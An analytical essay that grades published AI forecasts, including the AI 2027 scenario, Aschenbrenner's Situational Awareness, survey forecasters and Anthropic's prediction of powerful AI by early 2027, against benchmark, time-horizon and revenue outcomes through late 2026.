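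Staying on schedule also gets harder after the end of 2025, because the model's line becomes much steeper. It reaches an 80% horizon of about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the end of 2026. A comparable run of the group's newer model reaches a horizon of about a year by then. In METR's November 2026 update, GPT-6 Astra had a 50% horizon of about 40 hours. METR's 80% horizons tend to be about a fifth as long, which suggests an 80% horizon of roughly eight hours. Reaching 120 hours would take almost four more doublings, or 14 months at the recent rate. By this rough estimate, time horizons are about a year behind a line that they were matching in February.

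### Predictions without numbers

The group thought most of the scenario's unnumbered predictions were on pace. As predicted, companies advertised agents as personal assistants that could order food or book a trip, those agents struggled to find regular users, and coding agents worked more independently. But the race between companies was closer than in the scenario, where OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months. The group estimated the real lead at zero to two months.

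Some of these successes required little foresight. A long passage about how companies write rules for their models' behaviour was already true when the scenario came out, as the authors say. Others depend on reading a vague word generously. The scenario said companies would "frequently" update their models after training. One reader had taken this to mean every day or week, and gave the prediction a B or B minus. The authors wrote the predictions and also decided what counted as fulfilling them, so this half of the grading is weaker evidence than the half with numbers.

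### The grade goes up

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues raised their estimate of the pace of real progress to between 70% and 90% of the story's pace, depending on which measures they used and how they averaged them. They used 75% to date the arrival of the Automated Coder to mid-2027. If progress ran at 65% of the story's pace for the first nine months and averaged 75% over the first sixteen and a half, it must have run at about 87% over the last seven and a half.

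But the two grades covered different predictions. The second left out the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, including the miss on SWE-bench, and the computing forecasts for late 2025. Leaving out older forecasts makes sense for measuring the current pace, since new readings replace old ones. It would be a bad way to record how often the forecasts were right, because old misses would no longer be counted.

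The largest error in August was about public attention to AI, which hadn't risen at all in the survey AI Futures Project had chosen. AI seemed far more prominent to the group than a year earlier, so it wondered whether it should have picked a different survey. It also counted the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", as more of a miss. In that chapter, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a national priority, but the group saw no sign that this had happened. It thought the previous chapter, on the automation of coding, was very accurate. Kokotajlo's 2021 story also succeeded on technology and failed on politics and public opinion.

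In November, 19 months after the scenario was published, the AI-driven speed-up that Lifland and colleagues drew from METR's report on Anthropic was five months ahead of it, so the multiplier would be 24 divided by 19, or about 1.26. In February the same group had scored uplift, a closely related measure, at 17%. Some of this jump must be real, but some of it comes from replacing the authors' guess with METR's estimate. A quantity that changes this much with the method of measurement shouldn't carry much weight in an average.

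### Whether 65% is a good grade

Kokotajlo and colleagues expected a grade below 100%, since their own medians were later than 2027. In the story, AI passes the human level in mid-2027, 27 months after publication. Kokotajlo's median was 2028, about 39 months after publication if we take the middle of the year, so he expected reality to run at about 69% of the story's pace. Lifland's median of 2031 implies about 36%. A pace of 65% is close to what Kokotajlo expected and nearly twice what Lifland expected.

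This is a success for the team's view of how fast AI would improve over the story's first year or so. It is much weaker evidence about superintelligence. Until early 2027 the story is mostly about better coding agents, growing revenue and larger data centres. A sceptic who expects AI to remain a normal technology could accept nearly all of that, and would disagree with the story only when AI takes over research. Suppose that a good grade for 2025 had a 70% chance if the story's predictions for 2027 were going to come true, and a 50% chance if they weren't. The good grade should then multiply the odds of those predictions coming true by only 1.4. In February the team guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident either way.

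### An outside count

A tracker maintained by someone with no connection to the scenario's authors avoids the problem of self-grading. The maintainer split the scenario into 53 predictions. In April 2026 the count was as follows.

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead of schedule | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The first three rows add up to 27 predictions, or 51% of the total. Leaving out the predictions that nobody could test yet raises the share to 61%, and also leaving out the "emerging" ones raises it to 87%. The strictest count includes only the 14 predictions, or 26% of the total, that had come true, since a prediction that is on track in 2026 can still fail in 2027.

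The maintainer also noticed that the predicted dangers were arriving before the predicted abilities. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws by itself, which the scenario's AI can't do until early 2027. But SWE-bench scores were behind the scenario's forecast. AI agents gather the evidence, and one person approves every verdict. Every prediction counts equally, so readers can learn little from the total about whether the important predictions are the ones coming true.

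### *Situational Awareness* after two years

Aschenbrenner's essays turned two in June 2026, and a scorecard published at the time graded eight of their claims.

| Claim | Evidence by mid-2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms college graduates at office work by 2025 or 2026 | about 83% on GDPval, a test of professional tasks | on track |
| Effective compute grows tenfold a year | about right in a 2025 audit | on track |
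| Investment heads towards a trillion dollars | ahead of his projections | on track, exceeded |
| Freely available models fade, and secret algorithms give America a lasting lead | Chinese open models three to six months behind | wrong |
| AGI by 2027 | strong coding, but no research done alone from start to finish | open |
| The American government starts an AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | more involvement, no project | open |
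| AI research accelerates explosively between 2027 and 2029 | | too early |
| Superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage in the 2030s | | too early |

Nathan Delisle audited the effective compute forecast in June 2025. He checked each driver of growth separately and found the overall pace "roughly supported", with individual models up to half an order of magnitude above or below the trend line. At tenfold growth a year, that gap equals six months of progress, so one model launch can't show whether the trend is half a year early or late.

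In March 2026 Jamie Harris evaluated a wider range of the essays' claims. He found that new models hadn't felt as shocking as predicted, and that AI revenue was at most about $60 billion a year, compared with the $100 billion in Aschenbrenner's sketch. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

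The scorecard's one "wrong" concerns secrecy more than how fast AI improved. Aschenbrenner wanted the companies to guard their models and methods as state secrets because he thought this would keep America ahead. If anyone can download a nearly equal open model a few months later, secrecy protects that lead for only those months. A commenter objected that open models were still well behind and that investors clearly thought the leading companies had an advantage. The scorecard's author partly agreed, since open models can thrive without catching up, and promised to reconsider the verdict if the gap grew beyond 18 months for two consecutive generations of models.

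Aschenbrenner did well on the quantities he extrapolated and badly on a question about competition, which he couldn't answer from a trend line. His claim about AGI is still undecided. The scorecard's "on track" rating for office work is generous, because the deadline was only months away and a high score on a test of professional tasks doesn't show that a model can do the job.

### Forecasters who wrote no scenario

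These grades are more informative when compared with those of people who forecast the same period without writing a scenario. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had some background in AI, usually five years or less. They were unusually bullish, with half expecting that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

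| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real programs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
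| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Survey respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench, as *AI 2027* did, and underestimated hacking and revenue. Part of the revenue error came from the survey form, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew 4.8-fold, so their forecasts would still have been far too low with the correct starting figure.

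Survey respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median estimates were 60% for cyberattacks, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for models acting on their own. All three ratings went up. The medians' average Brier score is 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time, although three related questions are far too few to judge the group by.

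People who expected human-level machines by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts, on average, than those who expected them later, but neither group was significantly more accurate. A year of benchmark scores therefore didn't favour either group's timeline.

Todd's review of the following months found a much more consistent error, with almost everyone expecting AI to improve too slowly. He scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, and AI experts did somewhat better. Many of the forecasts come from LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute that Todd joined in August 2025. Most of its forecasters expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, but AI reached that in April. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion by the same date,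 but revenue passed that figure in July.

Todd predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel. The actual score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest's respondents forecast several months before Todd and got the 2025 score almost exactly right. They were a self-selected group of newsletter readers, but they judged the pace of progress on this subject better than superforecasters, who earned their name on questions about world politics.

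Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he wasn't sure that this would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old one and the new one. He also read test scores too literally. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, and on the same trend a score can go from 10% to 20% in the same time, rather than to 12%.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven, the Navier-Stokes problem. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

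Most forecasters predicted no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and Todd thinks they were right. He may have overestimated revenue, since his median forecast for all the leading companies combined was $225 billion at the end of 2026. Forecasters mainly underestimated how fast AI's capabilities and revenue would grow, while the wider economy and public opinion changed no faster than they expected.

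### Cotra's correction

Ajeya Cotra came third in the AI Digest survey, so carelessness probably doesn't explain her misses. In January, her median forecast for AI's time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Seven weeks later, after the February result for Claude Opus 4.6, she wrote that it was no longer very plausible that AI would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

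METR's November figure of about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra is well above her January median but close to the edge of the range she had allowed for. Her March guess may turn out to be worse than her January one, since forecasters can easily overcorrect after being too slow. Getting from 40 hours to 100 takes 1.3 doublings, or almost five months at the recent rate, which would be the spring of 2027. However, measurements at these lengths are too poor to rule out 100 hours.

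### Company leaders

Todd thinks the heads of AI companies have been slightly too optimistic. Anyone who expected the things they promised in six months to arrive in six to 18 months would have made good forecasts.

By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* had settled five prominent public predictions. The only one that came true was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Three of the four failed predictions came from company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AI would be writing 90% of code, Elon Musk of xAI said it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said agents would join the workforce in 2025.

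The two verdicts are compatible. The ledger covers the most prominent predictions and marks each one as a hit or a miss, so a claim that comes true six months late counts as a miss. Todd asks how late it was. That is more useful to someone deciding when to prepare, but it can be too lenient, because it can't assign a delay to a prediction that hasn't come true yet, such as Musk's.

### Anthropic's date

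Anthropic made the boldest prediction of this kind as a company. In March 2025 it told the White House that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027, able to match or beat Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, turned this into something an observer could check. It took powerful AI to mean systems that could do all three of the following with virtually no human help:

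- carry on AI research at least as fast as people would
- do the remote research work of almost any given company or laboratory, in most scientific fields
- do the great majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

Redwood Research proposed to call Anthropic's prediction false if AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027. Anthropic hadn't given a probability, so Redwood assumed about 50%. Redwood's own estimate was 6%.

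Apart from Amodei's statements about code, Anthropic hadn't given any milestones for 2026 that would test the prediction early. The post therefore worked backwards from powerful AI arriving in March 2027, mostly by compressing the timeline of *AI 2027*.

| Date | Research engineers work faster by | Company tasks that AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | one day |
| June 2026 | almost 3 times | two weeks |
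| September 2026 | about 5 times | many months |
| December 2026 | | all research engineering |
| February 2027 | | all AI research |

To compare METR's horizons with the last column, the post suggested halving them, because a company's own tasks are harder for AI than METR's. Half of 40 hours is 20, or two and a half working days, which puts AI in November 2026 between the March and June rows. Its position in the speed-up column depends on whose estimate is used. Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about 12 times, far above the September row, while Kokotajlo's estimate for coding in August was 2 times, just above the March row.

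Anthropic's recent statements describe systems well short of powerful AI. Cotra reports that the company said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires AI to make overall progress twice as fast. Cotra thinks METR's report shows that Anthropic has already met it. METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. In September Amodei argued for slowing down to gain "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability", according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time to* (2026). He evidently didn't think models had reached those levels yet.

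Progress is behind the timeline that would have made the prediction likely, but the prediction could still come true. In November, the AI Futures Project's most aggressive method gave February 2027 as the date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, the same month as the table's last row. Most of the group's other methods gave dates in the second half of 2027, after the July deadline.

Redwood Research's scepticism hasn't held up perfectly either. Its main argument was that powerful AI so soon would require progress far above trend, and the trend it used implied a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of three hours by the end of 2026. AI passed the three-hour figure eight months early and more than doubled the 16-hour figure. If powerful AI clearly hasn't arrived by July 2027, a 6% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.004 and a 50% forecast will have a score of 0.25. If it has arrived, the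 6% forecast will have a score of 0.88.
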